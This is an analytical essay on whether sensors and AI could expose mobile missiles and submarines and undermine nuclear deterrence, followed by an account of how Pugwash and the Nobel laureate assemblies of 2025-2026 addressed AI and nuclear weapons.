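To assess hardening, Lieber and Press compared the American arsenal of 1985 with that of 2017. About a quarter of the land-based missiles of 1985, and practically all the submarine-launched ones, would have exploded too far from a missile silo to destroy it. By 2017 none would have missed, although some would still have failed in flight. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that this accuracy also allows an attacker to aim several warheads at one silo. Previously, a near miss might have destroyed the warheads behind it. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode higher, which reduces fallout, and Lieber and Press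 feared that this would make a first strike more tempting.

In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the network satellites and aircraft could watch. They found extensive coverage, but admitted in a footnote that the result would not carry over to countries as big as Russia or China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area. For submarines, they relied on the US Navy's record of tracking Soviet boats during the Cold War, since current performance is secret. Ludvik points out that this record shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could be again, but not how vulnerable they are now.

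*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), their summary for policymakers published by the Belfer Center, concedes that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge. The following year, for example, researchers used commercial satellite pictures to locate an undeclared North Korean missile base about 85 miles from Seoul, KETR (2018) reported. The pictures showed barracks, maintenance buildings and the tunnels that shelter the launch trucks, but not which trucks were inside that day, which an attacker would need to know.

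AI helps with part of this. A program can search far more pictures than any team of analysts, detect that a gate has opened or a convoy has left, and direct another satellite to look closer. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the combination of AI, drones, cloud computing and data analysis as a model for how advanced technology is changing warfare in general. But a program cannot find a launcher in a picture taken before the launcher left its tunnel, and it may mistake a good decoy for a launcher as readily as a person would.

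Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal. Li had used a similar question to argue for talks. Their technical findings were fairly similar, as Li also thought American warheads could destroy any Chinese missile whose position was known. The political conclusions depend more on whether one thinks being able to disarm a rival makes a country safer.

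### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

The debate turned to submarines in February 2020, when the Australian National University published *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent* (Medcalf, Mansted and colleagues, 2020), a collection of essays on missile submarines around the world. In the chapter *Prospects for Game-Changers in Detection Technology*, Brixey-Williams (2020), co-director of BASIC, a British policy institute that works on nuclear weapons, collected public evidence of trends that favour submarine hunters. These included the spread of vehicles that carry sensors, better signal processing and easier continuous observation. Brixey-Williams also accepted that on the whole it had "proved easier to hide a submarine than find one".

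*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a companion study by the university, was much bolder. Starting from basic science, Bradbury, Bainbridge and seven colleagues expected that future technology would very likely let an enemy detect missile submarines by the 2050s. They expected countermeasures such as quieter machinery to help less than they had during the Cold War, reducing the likelihood of detection only from "very likely to likely". Carnegie Corporation, which also funds U.S. Pugwash, supported the publication.

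Quantum sensors attracted particular attention. They measure tiny changes in the state of atoms or electrons and can be extremely sensitive. *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (2020), a European Leadership Network paper whose opening section is headed "The race is on", examined whether they might expose missile submarines.

The Australian forecast covers thirty years and has to include sensors that nobody has built, so no experiment could confirm it. It is a useful warning to governments ordering submarines expected to serve into the second half of the century. It is less useful as a guide to the present, and most of the technical studies published since 2024 support the opposite conclusion.

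### Listening for submarines

Sound is still the best way to find a submarine. A passive sonar is a line of underwater microphones. A sound reaches each one at a slightly different moment, which reveals its direction. Pumps and propellers produce steady tones that a computer can separate from the irregular noise of waves, shrimp and merchant ships. Submarine builders respond by mounting machinery on flexible supports and designing quieter propellers. Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, both of which carry nuclear missiles, did in the Atlantic in 2009.

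Active sonar can detect even a silent submarine because it sends out a pulse and detects the echo. However, rubbery coatings absorb part of the pulse, and the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, because the echo requires a round trip. The submarine can then turn away.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, examined what these facts mean for a navy searching for a rival's missile submarines. Sonar software has to classify each faint sound as a submarine or noise, and a large search involves thousands or millions of such decisions an hour. If the software makes a million an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000, it will raise 240 false alarms a day, each of which may require an aircraft to investigate. An operator can make the software ten or a hundred times stricter, but it will then miss the quietest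 submarines, the most important ones to find.

Moving targets are also harder to find. Suppose 100 underwater drones search 10 million square kilometres of ocean, each travelling at 20 km/h and detecting any submarine within 5 kilometres, which is a generous assumption. Together they cover an area equal to the whole region in about three weeks. If they swept in neat lanes, they would be certain to find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may enter water that a drone has already searched. The standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding it as 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *t* is the time spent and *T* is the time for one complete sweep. That chance is 63 per cent after three weeks and reaches 95 per cent after about nine. The drone that finds the first submarine also has to keep following it while the search for others continues.

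Some countries' missile submarines face a greater risk of detection than others'. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Their Trident missiles can fly about 12,000 kilometres, so they don't need to approach an enemy's coast. Chinese and Russian missile submarines mostly stay near home in "bastions", waters that aircraft, ships and mines can protect, partly because the US Navy might hear them leaving port and follow them into the open ocean. Even so, a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began.

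Stefanick concludes that new sensors will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over the next 20 years. A country can install and repair sensors much more easily in its own waters than across an ocean, and it can use them to detect attack submarines hunting its missile submarines. China is already doing some of this. Its leaders call their network of seabed sensors an "Undersea Great Wall", according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a policy institute in Washington. Clark says the network might track American submarines in the South China Sea, but that new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent.

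An enemy could also try to track a submarine by attaching a beacon to its hull in port. Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work, because the home navy can guard the harbour and inspect the hull, and any signal strong enough for a distant enemy to receive would also alert the crew.

*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, modelled how warmer water affects the path of sound. In most of the areas it covered, the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine is shrinking.

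### Wakes, lasers and magnetism

A missile submarine is about 170 metres long, and as it moves it leaves a trail of turbulence and slightly altered temperatures. The trail can sometimes reach the surface and change the pattern of small waves, which radar satellites can record under favourable conditions. But a submarine moving slowly at depth leaves very little trace on the surface, wind and currents soon obscure it, and Stefanick found no public evidence that radar could search the open ocean this way. An aircraft can also shine a laser into the sea and look for the reflection, but a submarine can usually escape detection by going deeper.

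Magnetometers can also detect a submarine's steel hull. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an MIT undergraduate thesis, explains that from far away the hull behaves like a bar magnet, whose field weakens with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the signal to an eighth, and a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect the submarine at most ten times as far away.

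The manufacturer of a detector that the US Navy is buying for its helicopters claims a range of 1,200 metres. A thousandfold improvement would extend that to about 12 kilometres and let one sensor cover 100 times the area, though this is still a small patch of ocean.

Coy reaches a similar limit of roughly 10 kilometres by assuming that a navy could take to sea the most sensitive laboratory instruments, which doctors use to measure the brain's magnetic fields. But the aircraft, the waves and the rocks below all produce magnetic noise. In one experiment that Coy cites, random fluctuations of 0.01 nanotesla remained after the researchers filtered the data, about 100 times the smallest signal the laboratory instrument could detect. With that much noise, Coy's formula gives a range of less than 3 kilometres. A more sensitive instrument would not help, because it would also measure the noise more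 precisely.

Coy also cites an estimate that a permanent watch would take about a million floating sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres. Watching only a patrol area would take far fewer. Each sensor would cover about 314 square kilometres, so a million would cover nearly all the world's oceans, but a patrol area of 20 million square kilometres would need about 64,000 if none of their circles overlapped. Deploying even that many would be an extraordinary undertaking, and the other side would surely notice and could collect or sink the sensors.

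Navies can also reduce a submarine's magnetic signal. They already demagnetise submarines at special facilities, and could fit them with coils that produce an opposing field. The Soviet Union built some submarines of titanium, which is not magnetic.

The word "quantum" has caused some confusion, because the existing helicopter detector is already a quantum instrument that measures the behaviour of helium atoms. In 2025 Chinese engineers reported a drone-carried magnetometer designed to work near the equator, where the direction of the Earth's field creates blind zones for ordinary detectors. According to 19FortyFive, citing the South China Morning Post, its sensitivity would match that of the detector NATO countries use. That would be useful, but far short of a thousandfold improvement. The Guardian has described a "drumbeat of declarations" about submarine detection, mostly from China and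 often speculative.

### What AI adds under water

The most thorough recent assessment is by Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer at MIT. In his talk *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he described making rough physical estimates for each sensor proposed as a way to expose missile submarines. He found that quantum sensors and new kinds of sonar would not expose them because they do not address what limits detection. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

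AI applied to passive sonar was the only combination that passed. A program trained on recordings can learn to recognise faint patterns that conventional processing misses, or to rule out a passing trawler. In the published article, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary and judges a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades.

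There are good reasons to expect a limit to what AI can detect. No program can recover a sound that noise has drowned out completely. A navy can also train its software on thousands of recordings of merchant ships, but it may have very few of a rival's newest submarine on patrol. AFCEA reported that a company working on AI for magnetic detection with US Navy support had to use simulated submarines and had not yet tested its instrument over open water. The rival can also use decoys that play false submarine noises.

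AI could also steer the vehicles that carry the sensors. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes how swarms of cheap robotic craft could find and follow missile submarines, but says they cannot yet send data in real time from deep water. A drone would therefore have to stop following a submarine to surface and report it.

Not everybody agrees with Sanchez. A January survey by the European military research body Finabel (2026) suggests that new sensors, uncrewed craft and computing may help break the long stalemate between submarines and their hunters. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale goes much further, arguing that a country with a large enough lead in AI could get round its rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could produce new ones, and might then be able to disarm it within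 two to five years.

This is a personal estimate, and designing a sensor takes less time than building thousands and putting them in the sea. But it does point to the least secure part of Sanchez's case, his timetable for software. I would put more weight on his physics, because the cube law for magnetism will not change, while his judgement about sonar rests on algorithms that researchers had published by the time he wrote. AI has improved quickly, navies don't publish their best work, and "decades" is a long time.

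### Finding one and destroying all

Much of the disagreement disappears once finding individual weapons is distinguished from being able to destroy them all in a first strike. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of knowing where each one is at a given moment. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 35 per cent chance of knowing where all ten are. For 20 missile trucks, each with the same 90 per cent chance of being located, the figure is 12 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of locating all ten submarines, the enemy would need about a 99 per cent chance of locating each one.

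In 2006 the United States had about 2,000 warheads on 14 submarines, an average of 144 each. Missing even one submarine would be catastrophic for an attacker. So even if the Australian forecast is right and detection becomes "likely" by the 2050s, that would not mean anyone could safely launch a disarming attack.

The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, however. An enemy that had broken a navy's codes, or discovered a tone that every submarine of one class produces, might find them all. Such a breakthrough is probably a greater danger than gradual improvement in sensors, and physical estimates of detection range cannot rule it out. Conversely, one new countermeasure could hide the whole fleet.

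An attacker also has to keep track of every target until its weapons arrive. If the attacker loses track of a submarine moving at a quiet 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres after an hour. After a day the area is about 155,000 square kilometres, larger than Greece, and the search has to start again.

Some analysts think even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack well, because no sane leader would accept a small chance of losing several cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, describes this as the optimistic end of the debate. In support of this view, Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals during past crises but have never carried one out. Several other things restrained them, including the fear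 of conventional war, so the record does not prove that a few hidden warheads were enough to deter an attack.

### Why fear can come first

A government that owns these weapons sees the numbers differently, because it does not know how good its enemy's sensors are and the enemy has good reason to keep that secret. The United States, for example, could hardly reassure China by disclosing which Chinese submarines it had failed to find. A cautious government may therefore act on the possibility that the sensors can find its weapons, years before they actually can.

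Li wrote in 2007 that China kept its warheads separate from its missiles, which made accidents and theft less likely. As long as Chinese leaders believed they could hide their missile trucks, they had no need to change this practice. If American claims about radar satellites convinced them otherwise, they might drive the missiles around with warheads attached, even if the claims were false. American leaders who believed the same claims might take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan. Li recommended discussions to correct the mistaken beliefs on both sides, beginning between non-governmental experts because the Bush administration was reluctant to negotiate with China as a nuclear equal.

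Space-based radar worried Chinese specialists. *China & Nuclear Arms Control* (2009), the Union of Concerned Scientists' translated summary of a paper by Li and Nie Hongzhen, lists its development among the American policies that were putting new pressure on China's nuclear forces, along with missile defences and the movement of submarines to the Pacific. The United States had cancelled the satellites by then. The paper does not show that radar alone changed any Chinese decision, since the other pressures were also real.

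Pakistan may already have taken this kind of risk. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* cites journalists' reports that Pakistan moves nuclear weapons in unarmoured civilian vehicles on ordinary roads to avoid detection. A van in traffic is hard for a satellite to pick out, but it is easier to rob than a guarded convoy. At the Rome meeting in July 2026, Pugwash participants warned that AI surveillance might encourage concealment and deception. Better concealment also makes inspectors' work harder.

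At sea, operations unrelated to nuclear weapons could cause fear. In a conventional war, the US Navy would hunt Chinese attack submarines, which operate in some of the same waters as the missile submarines. Beijing might not be able to tell which type the Americans were hunting. Stefanick quotes one analyst who recommends that the United States consider limiting such operations.

Steve Fetter, who had helped to measure the Soviet warhead on the *Slava* in 1989, wrote *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* with Sankaran (2024). They write that continuous tracking of submarines, trucks and bombers could weaken deterrence and start an arms race, but that the same technologies could give their owners better decoys, more reliable communications and earlier warning of an attack. A government that invests in these has less reason to build more missiles or put them on alert.

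Restraint in anti-submarine warfare would also help. An essay from the Australian project, published by The Strategist, proposes that countries hold back from deploying new anti-submarine weapons, as they once accepted limits on missile defence. This would be difficult to arrange because the ships and aircraft that might threaten missile submarines also protect merchant shipping, and no navy will give them up. Quantum sensors also lack a forum of their own, as the United Nations noted in 2025 that no intergovernmental process was dedicated to quantum technologies and international security.

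## How the networks organise the work now, 2022 to 2026

Pugwash held a separate session on quantum technology at its 63rd international conference in November 2025. Ibbotson and Bordin write in *Working Group 6 Report* that the participants thought the risks were real and "a matter of when, not if". This is a bolder view than that of the published studies of submarine detection, most of which found quantum sensors much less threatening than headlines suggested. But the participants also thought Pugwash could help correct exaggerated fears, and they wanted a permanent forum for quantum scientists and policymakers.

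Pugwash still works much as it did in the Cold War, by inviting people to talk in private and passing on what it learns. It now also runs standing projects and publishes summaries of many of its meetings.

### How a subject moves through Pugwash

Pugwash covers AI and sensors in its project on emerging technologies and strategic stability. Götz Neuneck, a German physicist who chairs the Pugwash Council, leads the project, which holds online seminars and workshops and produces policy briefs. Pugwash lists one staff member for it, Nicolas Ayala Arboleda, whose fellowship Carnegie Corporation funds. Ayala Arboleda is also the only staff member listed for a second project, on the effects of a nuclear war, led by Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist and Pugwash's secretary general.

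This work can take years to reach governments. Pugwash's project *Emerging Technologies and Strategic Stability* included three workshops on cyber security between December 2018 and January 2020, two in Geneva and one in Bariloche, Argentina. Pugwash published a document based on its discussions in November 2020 and held another workshop online in 2022. In June 2024 it reported that it had gained accreditation to the UN's working group on cyber security, where only governments make decisions. Gian Piero Siroli, of Bologna University and the physics laboratory CERN, attended the group's meeting that July, five and a half years after the first workshop.

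The networks' work on AI has moved faster. On 26 January 2025 Pugwash, IPPNW and ICAN held a public webinar on AI in nuclear weapons systems, moderated by Hallberg. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* lists among the speakers Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Pugwash put AI on the agenda of a working group in November 2025 and of a specialist meeting in Rome in July 2026. Three days after the Rome meeting, an assembly that Pugwash had helped organise issued a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

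### Working Group 6

The conference's sixth group, on emerging technologies and conflict, discussed quantum technology in November 2025. Its three other sessions covered weapons in space, AI and nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. No session was specifically about sensors, although the quantum and space sessions touched on them.

The space session produced the most specific proposals. It recommended a treaty against attacks in space, which could include a ban on missiles that destroy satellites. It also called for standards for spacecraft that approach other spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can refuel a satellite can also wreck one. It proposed that Pugwash present a UN working group with a recommendation against Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan, and against space-based missile defences in general.

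Participants in the AI session mostly recommended further study. They wanted to establish how different kinds of AI, such as language models and data mining, feed into nuclear organisations before Pugwash argued for particular rules. They noted that "human control" has no single definition and means different things at different levels of a system. They also wanted senior policymakers to spend more time with the managers of technical programmes. Some participants saw a peaceful use for AI in assisting negotiations.

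The session's advice to find out what a machine does before regulating it was sensible but late. Eight years earlier, participants in RAND's workshops had tried to separate the dangerous military uses of AI from the harmless ones. The AI proposals were also addressed mainly to Pugwash itself, whereas the space proposals had a named recipient.

Participants in the session on chemical and biological weapons recalled that Pugwash had often debunked exaggerated threats in that field. They asked for more work on verification, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, and for help sending young members to treaty meetings. Ibbotson and Bordin record an "overall consensus" on only one point, the need for education.

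### Twenty specialists in Rome

The consultation in Rome on 13 July 2026 was smaller and more focused. Twenty people from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry discussed four subjects: the general challenges of AI, its use in nuclear warning and command, its use in arms control, and lessons from the control of nuclear and other weapons that could apply to governing AI. Pugwash then published a summary without attributing views to anyone.

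This helps company employees and former officials speak freely, but a government reading the summary cannot tell whether one person held a view or nineteen did. Experts on the TPNW's advisory group, by contrast, put their names to a joint text.

The participants wanted Pugwash to stop producing broad studies of AI and nuclear command and to work on practical proposals for transparency, verification and new institutions. The options included an AI security summit, an international body to set standards, and a worldwide industry association for AI safety. Pugwash also reports that AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons, and that governments know little about how these companies build and deploy their systems.

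The summary says that rules should concentrate on the military uses of AI and should not try to regulate all AI development, but the declaration that followed three days later calls for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The summary is not Pugwash policy, so this is not a formal contradiction, but an official who received both documents might reasonably ask which position Pugwash holds.

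### Other groups doing similar work

IPPNW set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat at its world congress in Nagasaki in October 2025. The group demands that the nine nuclear-armed states not integrate AI into nuclear command and control, and that governments not treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's electricity needs. The second demand has little to do with warning systems, but it fits the physicians' wider concerns about nuclear technology.

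The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, has a Science and Technology Advisory Group of experts from universities, government and business who advise it on its programmes. At a meeting in Washington, the group discussed AI in nuclear decisions alongside biosecurity, space and the effects of nuclear weapons. NTI has since started a programme on AI and emerging technology called FutureSafe, under its vice president for science and technology, Dimitri Kusnezov.

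Student/Young Pugwash, the British organisation's branch for students and people under 30, devoted its 2024 conference at King's College London to AI. *AI*, compiled by Gill and Street, contains five articles by speakers, on subjects from nuclear deterrence to the defence company Anduril. Each article represents only its authors' views. The Federation of American Scientists has also held a series of workshops on AI.

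| Group | Membership | Funder | Form of output | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPNW working group | Drawn from the physicians' network | No outside funder named | Demands to governments | The nine nuclear-armed states and the public |
| Federation of American Scientists workshops | Invited specialists | Future of Life Institute, for the nuclear report | Workshops and a report | Policymakers, mainly American |
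| NTI advisory group | Experts from universities, government and business | No outside funder named | Advice on programmes | NTI's own leaders |
| Student/Young Pugwash | Free to students and under-30s | Run by British Pugwash | Annual conference, webinars and signed articles | Young people entering the field, and policymakers |
| Laureates' assembly, Chicago, July 2025 | About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts | Carnegie Corporation's logo on its website; Outrider Foundation among the hosts | Signed declaration and a public concert | World leaders |
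| Laureates' assembly, Rome, July 2026 | More than 200 laureates, scientists, religious leaders and AI company staff | Vatican as host; a dozen or so supporting organisations | Signed declaration | Governments, AI companies and the public |

The groups also differ in who has to agree to a text before it is published. More than 100 experts took part in the discussions for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, but the secretariat alone adopted the principles and took responsibility for them. This is quicker than negotiating every sentence, but it shows less about what the experts believe.

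### Nobel laureates in Chicago

The laureates' assemblies grew out of the annual meeting of Nobel Prize winners at Lindau, on Lake Constance. Laureates had warned of nuclear war from the nearby island of Mainau in 1955, and others did so again in 2024. The physics laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross and the Chicago physicist Daniel Holz then suggested a meeting on the subject, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, the Outrider Foundation and Pugwash hosted it.

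About 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025. Their off-the-record panels covered AI in nuclear command, missile defence, the climate effects of nuclear war and the psychology of decisions in a crisis, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The assembly's website describes the laureates as a "stand-in for the world's collective conscience", with the experts there to help them produce practical recommendations.

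In its paragraph on AI, *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) asks nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control, allow more time to judge whether information is reliable, and involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two-person rule would be a real change in the United States, where the president alone can give the order. It also addresses human error as well as AI, because the laureates acknowledged that people make mistakes too.

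Pugwash counted nine recommendations in the declaration, the University of Chicago counted 13, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War advertises 14 on its website. The university also mentions a call to use satellites and AI to help monitor nuclear tests, but the published text contains no such call.

Thirteen laureates and 40 experts issued the declaration on 16 July. Truthout's *Threat of Nuclear War Is Rising* reported that 127 laureates had signed by early August, and Physics Today later counted 129. More than 100 of them had therefore not been in Chicago and signed a text that others had negotiated. Their signatures show broad support among eminent scientists, writers and peacemakers, but they don't mean that the claims about AI were checked further.

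In July 2026 three laureates returned to the theme at Lindau. The full title of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) gives the half-life of our civilisation as 34 years. This corresponds to a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, since 0.98 to the power of 34 is about 0.5. A 1 per cent yearly chance would give a half-life of 69 years. Nobody can measure the yearly chance well enough to choose between 1 and 2 per cent, so the 34-year figure is a vivid way of stating a judgement.

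### How the Rome Declaration was made

IPPNW and the Chicago assembly started the second meeting, according to *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) on IPPNW's Peace and Health Blog. The Vatican was a willing host. The Holy See belongs to the TPNW, and in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV had published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that called for limits on AI. Schmidt gave a practical reason for going there in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), saying that he might reach a million people himself, "but the Pope can reach 2 billion."

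The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met on 14 and 15 July in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. The Domus Communis Foundation acted as its secretariat. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people came, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Public panels alternated with closed meetings, where working groups discussed what the declaration should say. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* describes one group that considered international law, AI regulation and the prospects for talks among the United States, Russia and China. Another group dealt with religious traditions and peace.

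The organisers had probably supplied much of the declaration's text before the participants met. Clarke quotes a sentence from the organisers' preparatory papers warning that "an equally dangerous AI race" is starting while the nuclear one gets worse, and the same sentence appears word for word in the declaration. The 200 participants also had only two days to write six principles on subjects ranging from nuclear launch to education.

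Two versions of the declaration are in circulation. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Bulletin's copy, asks nuclear-armed states to "strengthen strategic stability". The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), British Pugwash's copy, omits those words. The Bulletin's copy is probably the earlier draft, because it misspells the encyclical's title. The deletion would have suited abolitionists, some of whom dislike talk of stability because it can make deterrence sound worth preserving. It may also have been ordinary editing, since a few other phrases changed.

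On 16 July the assembly moved to Rome's city hall for the signing. Adibuah (2026), in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, Experts Sign Rome Declaration on Limits for AI*, reported that more than 200 people signed. ANU says the laureates who were present signed, and a photo caption in Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026) puts their number at over a dozen. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) says instead that more than 200 participants "affirmed" the text. Most likely, the whole assembly approved the declaration and the laureates signed it. Schmidt was one of the laureates who signed. The Elders, a group of former leaders that republished the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's text, say that Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege also did. The organisers later invited the public to sign as well.

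Much of the reporting came from organisations involved in the assembly. The Bulletin supported it. IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) appeared in collaboration with Soka Gakkai International, an arm of the Japanese Buddhist movement that also supported the assembly. Clarke wrote for the Arms Control Association's magazine, with additional reporting from its director, Kimball, who had spoken at the assembly (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). These reports are useful for establishing what happened at the assembly, but less so for judging whether it mattered.

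### What the declaration asks for

The declaration has six principles:

1. Governments and AI developers should share the benefits of AI and hold back from its most destabilising uses.
2. Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability if the models break them. Nobody should let AI improve itself fully automatically without the means to monitor and halt it.
3. No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and nuclear-armed states should review how AI might take over or manipulate their forces.
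4. Governments and companies should build the shared checks that would make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible.
5. Young people should receive education and mentoring on these dangers and a part in dealing with them.
6. Governments should negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time. Meanwhile, they should lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launch on warning.

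A treaty against "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems would presumably allow careful integration, and governments would probably consider their own work careful. IPPNW, which helped to start the assembly, wants no integration at all. Its board chair, Ruth Mitchell, argued after the meeting that AI is already entering these systems and that nobody can reverse the process, so the weapons must be eliminated. If Mitchell is right, IPPNW's demand for a permanent barrier between AI and nuclear weapons can no longer be met. The softer wording may have been necessary to get 200 people to agree.

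The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by Nikita Gryazin, welcomed the declaration as a starting point but said its value would depend on whether governments and companies acted on it. Gryazin also thought that Chicago's proposals for human control and decision time had been more specific. Chicago's rule requiring two people is more specific, but the Rome text calls for lower alert levels and a retreat from launch on warning, which the Chicago text does not mention and which would do more to give a leader time. Gryazin thought the proposed reviews were particularly valuable because states could repeat them as the technology changed.

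Gross told the audience at the signing that the declaration's suggestions were simple and that people had heard them before, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. That is certainly true of the nuclear suggestions, but the demand to slow AI itself was newer. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders made a similar request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Clarke calls this request vague. It isn't evidence that the declaration had persuaded them, because it came so soon after Rome and they had many reasons of their own.

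Another series of laureates' meetings, the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, met in Rome from 2 to 4 December 2026 to discuss nuclear threats, AI and the climate (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*).

### What the specialists may not know

Critics can fairly say that these networks grew up around physicists, doctors and diplomats, few of whom have built a modern AI system. One Student/Young Pugwash article describes the years from the late 2010s to the present as an "AI winter", a period of collapsing funding and interest, although those years brought ChatGPT and record investment. A mistake in a student collection is weak evidence about senior members, but Working Group 6 also had to recommend learning what the main kinds of AI do.

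The networks have responded by inviting people who know the technology. Computer scientists and industry staff took part in the Pugwash consultation, and the AI critic Gary Marcus spoke on a panel at Castel Gandolfo. This is only a partial answer, because guests can correct errors during a meeting, but technical knowledge is also needed when the summary is written and the next project is chosen. Company staff also bring their employers' interests. Participants in the Pugwash consultation warned that AI firms influence which forms of restraint people regard as realistic, and the same could happen at a disarmament meeting that relies on those firms for expertise.

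Secrecy is harder to overcome, because an outsider can't inspect the software in a warning centre or find out how often it is wrong. The networks can reply that some of the best analysis has never needed secret information. Li used published figures to calculate how far a missile truck could drive, and Parnas's argument about untested software applied to any missile defence. This approach works when physics or logic sets the limit, but not for a question such as whether Russian officers trust a particular program too much, which only Russian officers could answer.

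In the 1980s Velikhov could take a proposal from an American physicist to Gorbachev. The current networks have fewer visible connections of that kind. St Patrick's Pontifical University's *Prof. Winright to participate in Global Summit working towards the Rome Declaration* (2026) lists 20 universities and institutes due to send people to Castel Gandolfo. One, Tsinghua, is Chinese, and none is Russian. Nobody on the ten-person Chicago organising committee was from a Russian or Chinese institution. Hallberg told Nature that competition was replacing cooperation in science and international relations, and Nature reported that informal contacts like those between American and Soviet scientists had become rarer.

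A large public assembly is a poor place to look for such contacts, though. A Russian scientist with access to the Kremlin might talk at a small private meeting but avoid a signing ceremony full of cameras. The guest lists show that the laureates' declarations are mainly Western appeals, with some support from elsewhere, but they don't rule out private channels.

### Who chooses the guests, and who pays

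Self-selection is an old problem for Pugwash, where a small committee has always chosen whom to invite. People who think nuclear deterrence works well, or that AI will make it safer, have little reason to attend a meeting meant to prevent AI from being combined with nuclear deterrence. A Nobel Prize doesn't correct for this, because a prize for work on exploding stars or for a novel shows exceptional ability but doesn't show knowledge of warning radars.

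The organisers overlap as well. Hallberg runs Pugwash, sat on the Chicago committee, moderated the 2025 webinar and gave a keynote speech at Castel Gandolfo, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. Holz helped propose the Chicago meeting, directs a laboratory that co-hosted it, chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board and spoke at the Rome signing. The field is small, and without such people the meetings might not happen. But when their organisations endorse one another's declarations, there are fewer independent opinions than endorsing organisations.

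The best defence of an appeal is that it serves a different purpose from a study. Nobody expects a petition to reflect a random sample of opinion, and laureates can attract attention that a technical report won't. The problem arises when an organisation presents an appeal as a scientific finding. Pugwash avoided this by stating that the summary of its consultation did not represent a consensus.

The strongest research on funding is *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas (2022). They examined the income of leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed grant managers and current and former employees. They found that money from governments and companies with an interest in nuclear weapons was common, and that it limited what analysts wrote. Sometimes a donor or manager stopped a piece of work, but analysts also censored themselves. They also described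 "perspective filtering", which happens without pressure on anybody because money tends to go to people whose views already suit the donor.

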